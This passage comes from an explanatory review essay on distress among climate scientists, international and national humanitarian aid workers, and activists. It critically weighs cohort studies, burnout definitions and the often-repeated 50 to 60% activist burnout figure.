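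Haddaway and Duggan counted 135 direct expressions of negative emotion and 56 of positive emotion. These totals are a poor measure of how distressed anyone was, because a long, tearful speech and a passing remark could each count once. Participants' own words are more informative. One had wondered whether they were alone in never discussing these feelings with colleagues. Another, who believed strongly that people could adapt to the climate itself, realised that their real fear was that humanity would choose to let things continue. One wanted to keep some of their anger because it was motivating. Near the end, several thanked the group, and one said that connecting with others had been "probably my biggest hope".

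Haddaway and Duggan conclude that the therapy was worthwhile because everyone stayed, nobody openly disagreed and participants expressed appreciation. But the seven participants were strangers who had just spent two days together on camera, so they were probably inclined to be polite. They had also chosen to take part, when most of those invited had not. Haddaway and Duggan acknowledge both problems. They had already called for more "safe spaces" of this kind, so they were not neutral readers of the transcripts.

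Even if everyone felt better on the second afternoon, the reason may have been two days away from email in sympathetic company rather than the therapy. A fairer test would randomly assign volunteers to therapy or to something equally pleasant, such as a group field trip, to show what the therapy added. Both groups would answer the same questionnaires beforehand, straight afterwards and six months later. The last questionnaire would show whether any benefit lasted after they returned to work.

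It is also unclear whether the format would work inside a research institute. Strangers can speak freely because they don't have to see each other again, but a doctoral student might hesitate to cry in front of the professor who will write her references. In The Conversation, Haddaway and Duggan ask for more research before institutions routinely offer group therapy among colleagues.

### The dispute over feelings in public

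The New Jersey participants appear in the transcripts under pseudonyms such as "Speaker 2", but the scientists who described their feelings to the Guardian in 2024 often used their own names. Common Dreams (2024) reports that the newspaper contacted 843 IPCC authors and editors and 383 replied. Gretta Pecl, of the University of Tasmania, said she "could not feel greater despair over the future".

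In the University of Bonn's *Concern can provide the energy needed to tackle the problem* (2024), geographer Lisa Schipper describes how other scientists, including fellow IPCC authors, reacted when she and others expressed their fears. They were told that they were too pessimistic, and that expressing feelings was unhelpful and would fuel apathy. This is Schipper's account, and the critics might put their case differently.

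Similar objections predate the Guardian survey. When Duggan began collecting letters, some people replied that scientists should be completely objective, according to Inside Story. The marine biologist Tim Gordon described the same expectation of complete detachment to Science News. Guilyardi and Masson-Delmotte (2019) argued more mildly that, with more than 20,000 publications on climate change a year, the challenge is to synthesise the findings and share them with society, not researchers' state of mind. That argument is compatible with wanting researchers to have support.

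Schipper, Pecl and a third IPCC author, Shobha Maharaj, replied in Nature Climate Change that scientists have emotional responses to climate change too. In the Bonn interview, Schipper argues that science is never free of values, because researchers' world views influence their choice of questions, methods and data. She thinks researchers should examine this influence openly. She also thinks deep concern can give people the energy to look for every cause and solution, but that emotions harm science when they drive researchers to abandon the subject.

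This is a good answer to the demand for complete detachment, which no scientist could meet, but it is weaker support for the claim that distress doesn't affect judgement. A frightened researcher might check a frightening result less carefully than a reassuring one, so open data and peer review still matter.

Schipper's argument about values does not settle the empirical question of whether public despair makes audiences apathetic. *Narratives of hope and concern* notes that much remains unknown about how audiences perceive scientists who communicate emotionally, and that many climate scientists play down their feelings to protect their credibility. A research institute can support its staff without waiting for the answer, because even if the critics are right about newspapers, their argument gives no reason to stop scientists talking to each other in private.

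### Distress caused by employers and governments

When the therapy group discussed climate change, they kept coming back to problems in their jobs that would remain even if the climate stabilised. One participant said that students expected support from scientists, who got none themselves. Another advised students to do experiments in pairs and document them, because people would doubt a discovery by a person of colour. Others worried that their research had little impact.

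Political attacks are also separate from grief about the climate. The Bath review notes that Scott Morrison, then Australia's federal treasurer, described opposition to the country's energy strategy as "ideological" and "pathological". A scientist can laugh about a remark like that with colleagues and return to work.

In the United States, the pressure changed in 2025, when the government began removing climate scientists from their roles. In April, the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 people writing the next National Climate Assessment, a report on climate risks that Congress requires. Kate Marvel, a prominent climate scientist, resigned from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies during this period. Jokes and emotional distance may help scientists endure such treatment, but these ways of coping can't restore a cancelled report or protect a government job.

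Climate grief alone may not explain departures like Marvel's. Forecasts of warming changed little between 2024 and 2026, while the government's treatment of climate scientists changed a great deal. If many more federal climate scientists left in those years than before, their employer is the more likely cause. We can't tell from a single resignation whether departures rose, or how the people who stayed are coping.

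Some of those who stay may protect themselves by saying less. The Bath review cites research by Esa Väliverronen and Sampsa Saikkonen, who reported an increase in disturbing feedback to scientists between 2015 and 2017 and suggested that scientists may censor themselves more as political and organisational control grows. An American researcher might take the word "climate" out of a grant application, or turn down an interview. This may save her job, but if she believes the public needs to know what she has found, it is also likely to cause her moral distress. The Bath psychologists add that silence could deepen scientists' guilt and shame about not doing enough.

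We can tell the two kinds of distress apart by asking what would end each. If Marta's ministry released her flood map tomorrow, her moral distress over the delay would probably lift, but she would still grieve for the reef, so the two need different remedies. One study of judicial officers, who also face public vilification, found that those who were threatened more often had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The remedy it noted was outspoken support from a high authority, in that case the Attorney General. American climate scientists can hardly count on such support when the government is the source of the pressure.

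## What happens to the mental health of humanitarian aid workers

Most international aid workers seem to get through an assignment without lasting damage to their mental health, but a minority come home with worse mental health, and some of them decline further over the next two months. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on climate scientists because two research teams questioned the same people before they left, soon after they returned and again some months later.

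If a one-off survey found that 20% of returning aid workers were depressed, it wouldn't show whether they had already been depressed when they signed up. Surveying the same people beforehand would show that, but it wouldn't prove that the assignment caused any change. A nurse who comes back from South Sudan more depressed than she left may have lost a parent in the meantime. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow similar people who stayed at home, and neither team did.

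### The first cohort: depression rose and stayed high

The first study, *Psychological Distress, Depression, Anxiety, and Burnout among International Humanitarian Aid Workers* (Lopes Cardozo, Crawford and colleagues, 2012), recruited staff who were about to spend 3 to 12 months abroad. Of 40 suitable organisations, 19 took part and gave questionnaires to about 414 departing workers. Roughly half of the workers agreed to join, all from 17 of the organisations, because the other two returned no questionnaires. The study had usable answers from 212 people before deployment, 169 soon after their return and 154 three to six months later.

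The team measured anxiety and depression with the Hopkins Symptom Checklist, in which people rate 25 symptoms from 1 to 4. An average of 1.75 or more on the relevant items counts as elevated. Depression symptoms were elevated in 22 workers (10.4%) before deployment, 33 (19.5%) soon after return and 31 (20.1%) at follow-up. Dropouts can't explain the whole rise, because even if none of them had elevated symptoms, the rates among the original 212 workers would be 15.6% soon after return and 14.6% at follow-up.

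Anxiety also rose, to 20 people (11.8%) after return. The figure before deployment is uncertain because the paper reports it as 12 people and 3.8%, but 12 out of 212 is 5.7%. By follow-up, anxiety was no longer clearly higher than before deployment.

Before deployment, five workers (2.4%) had burnout in the strict sense of bad scores on all three scales of the Maslach inventory, and that number did not change significantly afterwards. However, high emotional exhaustion became more common after deployment and remained so at follow-up, while depersonalisation rose and then fell. Whether burnout increased after deployment therefore depends on whether exhaustion alone counts as burnout.

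### Past illness, chronic stress, support and motivation

A history of mental illness, which 41 of the 212 workers reported, had the strongest link with anxiety. Workers with such a history had 4.2 times the odds of being anxious. If 10% of people without one were anxious, about 32% of people with one would be. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues advise organisations to consider this history when they recruit. But in their model the link was the same before departure as afterwards, so it doesn't show that deployment harmed people with a past illness more than others.

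The team also asked about the chronic stressors of an assignment, including cramped housing, unreliable water and electricity, threatening checkpoints, heavy workloads and a lack of recognition. Each extra point on the scale of these stressors was associated with 11% higher odds of high emotional exhaustion, so a worker who scored ten points above a colleague had nearly three times the odds. The odds of depression were also 11% higher per point soon after return, but by follow-up the increase had shrunk to 3%, which could be due to chance.

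Each extra point on the social support scale was associated with 11% lower odds of depression. Workers with more support also had less general distress, a stronger sense of accomplishment and more satisfaction with life. Here too the link was the same at all three points in time, including before anyone had left, so it doesn't show that friends protect aid workers from the effects of an assignment. The link may also arise because depressed people see less of their friends or judge the support they get more harshly.

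Motivated workers were less likely to feel that they achieved little, with 7% lower odds for each extra point of motivation. The team notes that burnout could reduce motivation as well as result from a lack of it. Oddly, workers who rated their organisation more highly were more anxious. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues suggest that staff in a well-run organisation blame themselves when things go wrong, but they tested so many links that chance is at least as good an explanation.

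### The second cohort: anxiety fell

The second cohort was larger and came entirely from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Between 2017 and 2019, researchers told 689 staff leaving on assignments about the study, and 618 agreed to take part. Of these, 609 started the study, 502 answered after they returned and 373 answered again two months later. *Mental and physical health of international humanitarian aid workers on short-term assignments* (de Jong, Martinmäki and colleagues, 2021) reported the main results. *From Stress to Strength* (Martinmäki, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, reprinted them in full and added further analyses. MSF paid for the research and employs de Jong, but outside researchers collected the data.

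Most of them (78%) had been on an assignment before. They spent an average of six months away, most often in Syria or Iraq, the Democratic Republic of Congo or Bangladesh. The table shows how many scored above the usual thresholds on the questionnaires, including one for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a shocking event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge.

| Share above the threshold | Before leaving | After return | Two months later |
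|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Depression | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| PTSD | 2.6% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Burnout on all three scales | 4.1% | 5.5% | 6.0% |

Average scores for depression and PTSD symptoms did not change significantly, and anxiety went down. The clearest harm was tiredness. Vitality, on a 0 to 100 scale, fell from 71.5 to 62.8 and then rose to 68.3. Emotional exhaustion rose from 1.66 to 1.81 on a scale that goes up to 6. De Jong and colleagues write in their abstract that exhaustion improved after return, but it fell only to 1.78 and was still significantly higher than before departure.

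Anxiety most likely rose in one cohort and fell in the other because the two groups filled in the first questionnaire at different times. MSF staff did so in the last two weeks before they travelled, often between leaving home and flying out, while the earlier cohort answered anywhere from days to weeks ahead. Somebody about to fly to a war zone has good reason to be nervous, so MSF staff were probably more anxious than usual when they answered. If so, the later drop partly reflects relief at being back, and the survey could have missed a small amount of harm. Nerves are a less convincing explanation for the depression figures, which were three times as high before departure in the MSF cohort as in the earlier one.

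### What clinical interviews found

The 2017 to 2020 cohort also provides a rare test of whether questionnaires overstate mental illness. Two psychologists from outside MSF conducted structured interviews with 320 of the people who came back through the Amsterdam office, checking their symptoms against the criteria in the American psychiatric manual.

The interviewers diagnosed major depression in four people (1.3%), while 32% of the cohort had scored above the threshold on the questionnaire. They diagnosed anxiety disorders in 6.6%, compared with 20% by questionnaire, and PTSD in one person (0.3%), compared with 2.4%. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires overstated depression by a factor of 25, PTSD by a factor of eight and anxiety disorders by a factor of three.

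The two rates come from overlapping groups, since about 180 of the people who answered the questionnaires after their return had no interview. This matters less than it might seem. The questionnaire flagged 158 people for depression. If all 158 had the disorder and only four of them were interviewed, then 154 of the roughly 180 people without interviews would have to be depressed, which is not believable.

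The exact multiples are much less reliable. Two more diagnoses would have cut the multiple for depression from 25 to 17, and a second case would have cut the one for PTSD from eight to four. Some staff may also have concealed symptoms from an interviewer at their employer's office because they wanted another posting. In that case, the questionnaires were more accurate than the comparison with the interviews suggests.

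Lopes Cardozo and colleagues used the same checklist with the same threshold, so their 20.1% at follow-up is not the share of aid workers with clinical depression. The near-doubling from 10.4% is still informative because the same people filled in the same checklist each time, and a checklist that overestimates depression can still detect an increase.

Alcohol use disorder was more common than expected. The interviewers found it in 38 people, or 11.9%, though 33 of the cases were mild. The worldwide figure for alcohol and other substance use disorders is about 4%. MSF staff came mostly from Europe and North America, where drinking is common, so that comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Because nobody interviewed the staff before they left, we can't tell whether the assignment contributed to the disorder.

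Of the 38 people who had a diagnosis of any kind and also answered the follow-up survey, 28 had not used mental health services.

### Sorting 609 workers into trajectories

An average can stay flat while some people get better and others get worse, so *Health trajectories of international humanitarian aid workers* (de Jong, Martinmäki et al., 2023) grouped the 609 MSF workers by how their scores changed over time.

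Each worker's three depression scores can be plotted as a line that stays flat, climbs or falls. Growth mixture modelling is a statistical method that looks for a few typical lines, chosen so that each worker's own line lies close to one of them. The researchers don't tell the program in advance who is healthy. It tries sorting the workers into one to five groups and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The researchers then decide how many groups to keep and what to call them.

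They did this separately for five measures, with the following results in per cent. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Measure | Healthy | Worsening | Stable ill health | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms | 82 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Emotional exhaustion | 77 | 6 | 17 | none |
| Work engagement | 86 | 4 | 9 | none |
| Anxiety | 76 | 11 | none | 14 |
| Depression | 73 | 15 | 12 | none |

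The typical healthy worker scored 1.4 for depression before leaving, 1.4 after returning and 1.3 two months later. In the worsening group, which made up 15% of the cohort (about 90 people), the typical score rose from 1.6 to 2.0 to 2.4, crossing the threshold of 1.75 during the assignment and continuing to rise at home. The average for the whole cohort barely changed, going from 1.59 to 1.57 and back to 1.59.

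The often-quoted range of 73 to 86% is the size of the healthy group on the worst and best of the five measures, not the share of workers who stayed well in every respect. The share who were healthy on all five can't be higher than 73%, and is probably a good deal lower, because somebody can be healthy on PTSD symptoms and worsening on depression. The top of the range also slightly overstates how healthy workers were, because it comes from work engagement, which measures enthusiasm for the job. The 9% in the "ill health" group on that measure had average engagement, which isn't a sign of ill health.

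The percentages also depend on how many groups the researchers divide workers into. With four groups instead of three, the largest group would have shrunk from 73% to 67% for depression and from 77% to 63% for emotional exhaustion. De Jong and colleagues chose three because the result was simpler to interpret, although models with more groups scored better on the usual measures of fit. A safer summary is that roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of workers had low and fairly steady symptoms on any one measure.

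The trajectories come from questionnaires, so the 15% whose depression worsened were not all clinically depressed, but employers shouldn't dismiss them. Among those whose PTSD symptoms worsened, the typical score rose from 8 before leaving to 25 after return and 29 two months later, just below the cutoff of 31 to 33 for probable PTSD. About a quarter of PTSD cases start late, and a follow-up after two months would miss many of them.

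### Who got worse

Women had almost four times the odds men had of being in the worsening group rather than the healthy group for depression, and about three times the odds for anxiety. Each additional month on assignment raised the odds of worsening depression by 16%, so six extra months would more than double them.

The most consistent predictor was a personality measure called sense of coherence, which the sociologist Aaron Antonovsky proposed in the 1970s. It describes how far a person sees life as understandable, manageable and worth the effort. For depression, each extra point on the 13-to-91 scale was associated with 7% lower odds of being in the worsening group, so a worker who scored ten points above a colleague had about half the odds. But a person who answers that life seems meaningless may already be slightly depressed, so the scale could be measuring early symptoms. Martinmäki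 also reports that, in a different analysis of the same cohort, a higher sense of coherence before departure sometimes predicted worse health afterwards.

Workers with more social support were more likely to stay well, as in the first cohort. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of support was associated with 36% lower odds of worsening depression. Support did not clearly predict worsening on the other four measures, although people with more of it were less often in the groups with stable ill health.

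In this cohort, the number of previous assignments did not predict whether an aid worker's mental health would get worse. This is relevant to whether people get used to distressing work, which the Chilean survey of climate researchers left open. However, people who reacted badly to a first assignment may not have signed up for a second.

### Vicarious trauma and shocking events

Aid workers see a great deal of other people's suffering. MSF staff reported an average of 2.55 kinds of potentially traumatic event during the assignment, of which they had experienced only 0.74 personally and witnessed the rest. More than 40% had seen severe human suffering.

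This kind of exposure can lead to vicarious trauma. The psychologists Lisa McCann and Laurie Anne Pearlman introduced the idea in 1990 to describe therapists who treat survivors of violence. They argued that people rely on background beliefs, such as that the world is fairly safe and that most strangers can be trusted. A therapist can set aside one terrible story as an exception, but after hearing hundreds may start to treat danger as the rule, and may check the locks twice or stop trusting the babysitter.

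The interviewers found one case of PTSD among 320 MSF staff, far fewer than one would expect if witnessing suffering often led to the disorder. This is good evidence that full PTSD is rare soon after a short assignment. There is much less evidence here about vicarious trauma as a change in beliefs, because neither cohort study measured whether people came home less trusting or more afraid. A worker who had stopped believing that hospitals are safe places could still score well on every questionnaire.

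Do shocking events or daily working conditions do more to make aid workers ill? Martinmäki tested this with about 450 of the MSF workers after their return. The analysis compared four kinds of stressor:

- shocking events, counted from a list of 16 that people had experienced or witnessed;
- field stressors, such as workload, climate, travel and unclear communication;
- sexual harassment;
- general harassment, such as constant criticism or being treated worse than others.

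The table shows the percentage of the difference between workers that each stressor could account for on its own. "Distress" combines symptoms of anxiety and depression.

| Stressor | Distress, women | Distress, men | Exhaustion, women | Exhaustion, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking events | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Field stressors | 5.7 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Sexual harassment | 3.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
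| General harassment | 7.8 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 17.2 |

Field stressors and general harassment predicted outcomes much better than shocking events did in every column. When Martinmäki put all four predictors into one model, shocking events no longer predicted distress or exhaustion. But among women who had suffered a lot of sexual harassment, those who had been through more shocking events were also more distressed.

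I would not take the size of this gap at face value.

Workers reported only whether each shocking event had happened, but they rated how stressful each field problem had been. Depressed workers tend to rate everything as more stressful, so some of the link would appear even if working conditions had no effect. The list of field stressors also included some traumatic experiences, which blurs the distinction between the two lists. The analysis left out PTSD, the disorder most closely tied to shocking events.

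The first cohort provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Chronic stressors predicted both exhaustion and depression after return. Workers who had been through five or more shocking events had about four times the odds of high exhaustion of those who had been through none, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 13 times. However, shocking events as a whole were not a significant predictor. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues saw signs that the effect of such events on depression faded within months.

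Daily working conditions therefore seem to matter at least as much as shocking events for exhaustion and depression, but it is unclear whether the same is true for PTSD. This is fairly good news for employers, who can do more about workloads and bullying than about shelling. But all four stressors together accounted for only 15% of the differences in exhaustion among women and 22% among men.

### National staff, who live in the crisis

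Both cohorts consisted of international staff, who return home after their assignments. About 90% of aid workers are national staff, who work in their own country and face a greater risk of death, injury and kidnapping than their international colleagues. When a foreign doctor leaves a refugee camp after six months, the local nurse who worked with her stays, and may have relatives living in the camp.

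*Stress, mental health, and burnout in national humanitarian aid workers in Gulu, Northern Uganda* (Ager, Pasha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 376 national staff from 21 agencies. Gulu was at the centre of a roughly two-decade war between the Ugandan government and the Lord's Resistance Army. More than half of the staff had experienced at least five kinds of traumatic event. 68% reported symptoms that suggested a high risk of depression, 53% of an anxiety disorder and 26% of PTSD.

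These rates are far higher than those in either international cohort, but they also come from questionnaires, without clinical interviews. The factor of 25 from the MSF staff should not be applied to the 68%, because questionnaires overstate rare disorders most, and depression is unlikely to be rare in a town that has been through a long war.

It is harder to tell how much of this distress comes from the job. If a schoolteacher in Gulu is as depressed as an aid worker there, the war is a better explanation than aid work. Martinmäki, summarising the Gulu survey and a review of similar studies, writes that national staff have rates of PTSD, depression and anxiety equal to or higher than those of comparable local groups. So the job may add to their distress in some places, but they would have much of that distress without the job.

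The MSF cohort provides limited evidence about national staff, because some of its international staff had previously worked as national staff in their home countries. Each year of that experience was associated with 27% higher odds of scoring above the threshold for depression after an assignment. The association had disappeared two months later, and it did not appear in the clinical interviews.

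In Gulu, staff with more social support, closer teams and fewer chronic stressors had better mental health, and women reported more symptoms than men. The same factors mattered among international staff, whose lives are very different. But Ager and colleagues surveyed the Gulu staff only once, so they could not show whether poor support came before or after poor mental health.

### After the aid cuts of 2025

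In March 2025 the US Secretary of State announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency. In June 2025 the UN refugee agency said it would cut about 3,500 posts. The researchers had finished collecting data on both cohorts by March 2020, so neither study can show how these cuts affected staff.

The earlier findings give reasons to expect the cuts to harm aid workers. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues list job insecurity among the stressors that may lead to burnout. People who keep their jobs are also likely to have more work and fewer colleagues to support them. Demand for aid had grown before the cuts. According to Martinmäki, the number of people who needed humanitarian help rose from 200 million in 2017 to 400 million by the end of 2022.

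Shortages can also cause moral distress. Martinmäki's dissertation opens with a fictional coordinator called Marco, whose camp runs short of supplies after an earthquake just as more families arrive. He has to make some patients wait, lies awake feeling guilty and starts to question the point of his work. A funding cut could put a real coordinator in the same position, who would also know that somebody chose to cause the shortage.

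Staff surveys since the cuts would miss people who lost their jobs. These include national employees in poor countries, who may have no other income and no employer-funded counselling. To measure how the cuts affected former staff, researchers would need to trace them and compare their answers with those they gave before 2025.

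## Why activists burn out, and why some stay

Unlike aid workers, whose contracts set an end date for each assignment, many activists have no contract, pay or fixed hours, so nobody tells them when they have done enough. Much of the research on how they burn out comes from Paul Gorski, an American education researcher and activist, and his colleagues, who mostly interview people who have already burned out. Their interviews explain fairly well how activists burn out but can't show how many do, although writers often repeat a figure of 50 to 60%.

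### Burnout defined by withdrawal

Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising (2019), in *"Nobody's paying me to cry"*, define activist burnout as the point at which accumulated stress from activism forces a committed activist to cut back or leave. The Maslach inventory instead measures burnout by its symptoms, usually in people who are still doing the work.

The two definitions can pick out different people. Suppose that Marta, the hypothetical coastal scientist, spends her evenings on a campaign to protect her reef. If she is exhausted, cynical about the campaign and convinced she achieves nothing, but keeps turning up, she would score as severely burned out on the inventory but would not meet Gorski's definition. If she quits because the stress gives her migraines, but still believes in the campaign and her contribution to it, she would meet Gorski's definition but might score badly only on exhaustion.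 Percentages based on the two definitions therefore can't be compared.

Defining burnout by withdrawal also makes it circular to warn, as researchers do, that burnout drives people out of movements, because only people who cut back or leave count as burned out. It would be more informative to know how many exhausted activists stay.

Many activists leave for reasons other than burnout. Driscoll (2020), in *When Ignoring the News and Going Hiking Can Help You Save the World*, treats burnout as a more or less involuntary form of dropping out. An activist may also leave because she has a baby or has lost interest. Simiti, reviewing research on how activists' involvement changes over time, separates people who give up politics from those who move to another cause or take a break and return, though all of them would appear as losses on an organisation's membership list.

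### The culture of martyrdom

Chen and Gorski (2015), in *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, interviewed 22 activists from a wide range of American movements. A news item from their university, George Mason, titled *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists*, gives the number as 30. But 22 is almost certainly right, since it appears in the paper's abstract and fits the "nearly two dozen" in VICE's *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*. The 30 may come from a separate study in which Gorski interviewed 30 racial justice activists.

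One of the 22 said that their movement had a "culture of martyrdom", and Gorski has used the phrase ever since. In such a culture, activists compare their own tiredness with the suffering of the people they want to help, so they feel they don't deserve an evening off and feel guilty if they take one. Gorski told VICE that it can become "almost a competition" over who will work themselves to exhaustion. In another of his papers, *Relieving Burnout and the “Martyr Syndrome” Among Social Justice Education Activists*, he writes that movements often see self-care as self-indulgence.

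According to The Society Pages, education activists whom Gorski and Chen interviewed felt guilty even for discussing burnout. This guilt probably helps the culture survive, because if everyone hides their exhaustion, each person sees only colleagues who appear to be coping and concludes that the weakness is their own.

Nialah Edari, who organised protests against police violence in New York in 2020, told Refinery29 (*Activists Are Burning Out*, 2022) that she had an "I'll sleep when I'm dead" mentality. She slowed down only after she found a bald spot and developed painful acne. Of the 22 activists in Chen and Gorski's study, 77% (which would be 17) attributed illnesses to burnout. One had caught pneumonia twice, and two blamed the stress of activism for their cancer. These are the activists' own explanations, and people who fall ill while working 70-hour weeks can easily blame the work even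 if it wasn't the cause.

Burnout can also spread through a group. The writer Hilary Rettig, quoted in Cox's (2010) paper on how activists keep going, argues that an activist who burns out deprives younger ones of a mentor, which makes them more likely to burn out too. Those who remain also have to take on the work of the person who left.

Some sacrifice is part of activism, and it can bring results. Refinery29 credits hard organising over abortion with limiting Republican gains in the 2022 American elections. Gorski accepts that all activists put the cause above their own needs to some degree, but objects when this damages their health. That is a sensible limit, but activists often don't notice they have crossed it until afterwards.

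### Personal motives, movement culture and infighting

Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising interviewed 17 American animal rights activists, including both paid staff and volunteers. Thirteen were women and five were people of colour. Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry* summarises the study in detail. The researchers sorted the causes of burnout into three groups.

One cause of burnout was the activists' own motives and psychology. Most said their personality and dedication led them to overwork, and they found it hard to stop thinking about how many animals people were abusing at that moment. One activist compared the work to "shoveling the sidewalk during a blizzard".

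The activists also blamed the culture of their organisations and the movement, including martyrdom. Some activists took pride in burning out. Organisations discouraged sick leave and personal time on the grounds that the animals were suffering more than the activists were. Paid staff blamed these conditions more often than volunteers did. Seventeen people are too few to establish a difference, but this suggests that some activist burnout is the ordinary result of a badly run workplace.

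The remaining group of causes was infighting and marginalisation. Women described men getting the promotions or taking credit for their ideas, and the campaign site Lady Freethinker reports that eight of the 13 women partly blamed sexism for their burnout. Activists of colour were frustrated that the movement's leadership was so white and that white colleagues seemed uninterested in changing it.

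Attacks from outside the movement barely featured. Faunalytics suggests that this is because American animal activists face milder punishment than, say, environmentalists in Brazil. Other American activists have faced worse. Thandiwe Abdullah, who helped launch a Black Lives Matter youth group in Los Angeles at 13, told Refinery29 that people repeatedly made false emergency calls to bring armed police to their home. They moved out and slept on other people's sofas, and later withdrew from the movement for a while. The causes of burnout that researchers find depend on which activists they ask.

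Racial justice activists had the strongest complaints about their own side. Gorski and Erakat (2019), in *Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements*, went back to Gorski's 30 interviews and analysed the 22 with activists of colour. These activists attributed part of their burnout to white colleagues in the movement, who:

- held racist or outdated views;
- undermined or dismissed the work of activists of colour;
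- would not act when someone needed to;
- became defensive or upset when race came up, which the study calls "white fragility";
- took credit for other people's work and ideas.

The activists had expected hostility from opponents and knew that they tended to overwork. They had not expected the same disrespect from people who had joined to fight it, and many described this as especially devastating. Similarly, harassment and working conditions predicted aid workers' distress better than shocking events did. When a colleague insults them, activists lose someone they were relying on, and they can't take the insult as a sign that their campaign is working, as they might if it came from an opponent.

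Gorski and Erakat recruited partly through places such as the Facebook page of the White Privilege Conference, whose followers have probably thought more about white colleagues' behaviour than most activists have. They also left the white interviewees out of this analysis, so it can't compare the two groups. But Jordan (2022), in *A Labor of Love*, independently reached the related conclusion that racism contributed to burnout among Black activists, other activists of colour and white activists. Jordan conducted 37 interviews and observed several movements over three years.

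Infighting can also be about words. Paxton Smith became famous in 2021 when she condemned Texas's near-total ban on abortion in her school graduation speech, and she later made educational videos. She told Refinery29 that people on her own side picked at her wording until she was afraid to speak at all. Gorski says he has seen activists almost come to blows over whether to say "equity" or "justice".

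### Five climate activists in Austria

Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, interviewed five people in their twenties and early thirties who had needed to stop or sharply reduce their activism because of the stress it caused. Some had lived in protest camps or been arrested several times.

The activists believed there was far too much work for far too few people. Sunny reasoned that if only 20 people were ever active, the workload could never fall. When the interviewer asked Beppo what would have helped, he said he had wished others would take on more responsibility. Lord and colleagues point out that he did not wish he had taken on less. In these activists' view, the climate determined how much work there was, regardless of how many people were available to do it.

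Hazel remembered friends boasting about how much they worked. Colleagues offered to take over some of Hazel's tasks, but Hazel refused to listen, explaining, "I somehow defined myself 100 percent by what I do."

It is less clear how much climate change itself wore the activists down. Lilly said that her burnout and her climate anxiety were connected. Hazel could push the worst facts aside before joining a movement but not afterwards, which does not fit the popular advice that action relieves climate distress. Beppo said that climate change made him sad but did not put him under pressure. His strain came from colleagues who panicked over every problem and from meetings for which he had to win people over in advance.

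In most cases a particular event finished things off:

- Police cleared the camp where Rose had spent a year, and she lost her daily routine and most of her friends at once.
- A city threatened to sue Hazel and others for millions, and then somebody set fire to a hut at the protest site with people inside, though nobody was hurt.
- Sunny collapsed in the bathroom one night and split her lip, and the hospital found nothing physically wrong.
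- Beppo came back rested from a holiday, worked one full day and was exhausted again.

When Beppo relapsed, he had begun to doubt whether confrontational protest was right for him. He described conviction and stress as opposite sides of a scale, so that a person can bear a lot of pressure until they stop believing in what they are doing. If he is right, a holiday will do little to help someone who has lost faith in the campaign. Beppo left once his team could manage without him.

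Lord and colleagues found exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of failure in these accounts, much as Maslach described in the helping professions. In these cases, withdrawal and the usual symptoms of burnout occurred together. Hazel suspected that climate activists face more pressure than other activists because they are working against a deadline, but the study included no activists from other movements for comparison.

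### Where the figure of 50 to 60% comes from

Lord and colleagues write that burnout affects an estimated 50 to 60% of activists, citing Gorski and Chen's 2015 article "Frayed All Over". That article is based on interviews with 14 education activists, too few to establish a rate for activists in general, and the interviews were about burnout, which makes them even less suitable for estimating one. Gorski and Chen may have taken the figure from an older work, but the citation doesn't show which one and gives no reason to treat the figure as a measured rate.

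A similar figure has a clearer origin but measures something different, the share of burned-out activists who quit. According to VICE, Gorski had by then interviewed more than a hundred activists, and roughly half of those who reported burnout had left their movements for good. Refinery29 repeats this as about half the activists in one of his papers. The magazine Mixte turns it into a claim that around 50% of American activists burn out at some point, and credits Gorski's study of racial justice activists. That study can't show how common burnout is, because Gorski accepted only people who had burned out.

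The two claims are very different. If 100 of 1,000 activists burn out and 50 of those leave for good, then half of burned-out activists leave permanently, but only 10% of all activists burn out.

These reports show at most that burnout often ended the involvement of the people Gorski interviewed. They may understate how often this happens, since people who left years ago are hard to find through activist networks. But some of those who had left "for good" may have returned since.

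Surveys that also include activists who have not burned out give a better idea of how common burnout is. In a survey of human rights advocates described by OpenGlobalRights' *Evidence of trauma*, 19% reported burnout, 19% appeared to have PTSD and 15% seemed depressed. Many did dangerous work, and 20% had been beaten, taken hostage or detained. The burnout rate is well below 50%, but the survey reached people who were doing human rights work, so it would have missed many who had left.

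Figures from two other surveys could be mistaken for burnout rates. Lord and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of student activists said that activism had harmed their psychological well-being, which is a much weaker claim than having to stop. In a poll of political organisers by the group re:power, reported in The Nation's *As the World Burns, Organizers Are Burning Out*, only 32% expected to be in the field in five years, but some of the rest may simply have wanted better-paid jobs.

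### What interviews with burned-out people can't show

Studying only activists who burned out also weakens the evidence about causes. If all 22 people in a study describe vicious infighting, but so would 90% of activists who never burned out, infighting does little to explain who burns out. Researchers would need to interview both groups, preferably starting before anyone had burned out, because people who leave in distress may remember their colleagues more harshly.

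The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Gorski is an author of most of them, and at least three papers draw on the same 30 interviews with racial justice activists. Several of the researchers are activists, and Erakat and Rising have both burned out. This probably helps them ask good questions, but it may also lead them to read their own experience into other people's answers.

For a master's thesis, Hanson surveyed 175 student activists about burnout, hope and whether they intended to quit. An article in The Conversation, apparently about the same research, reports that activists who were kinder to themselves had less burnout and felt less hopeless. The survey was not limited to activists who had burned out, which is an improvement on studies that were. But it is easier to be kind to yourself when you are not exhausted, so burnout could have caused the lack of self-compassion.

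### Activists who stay for ten years or more

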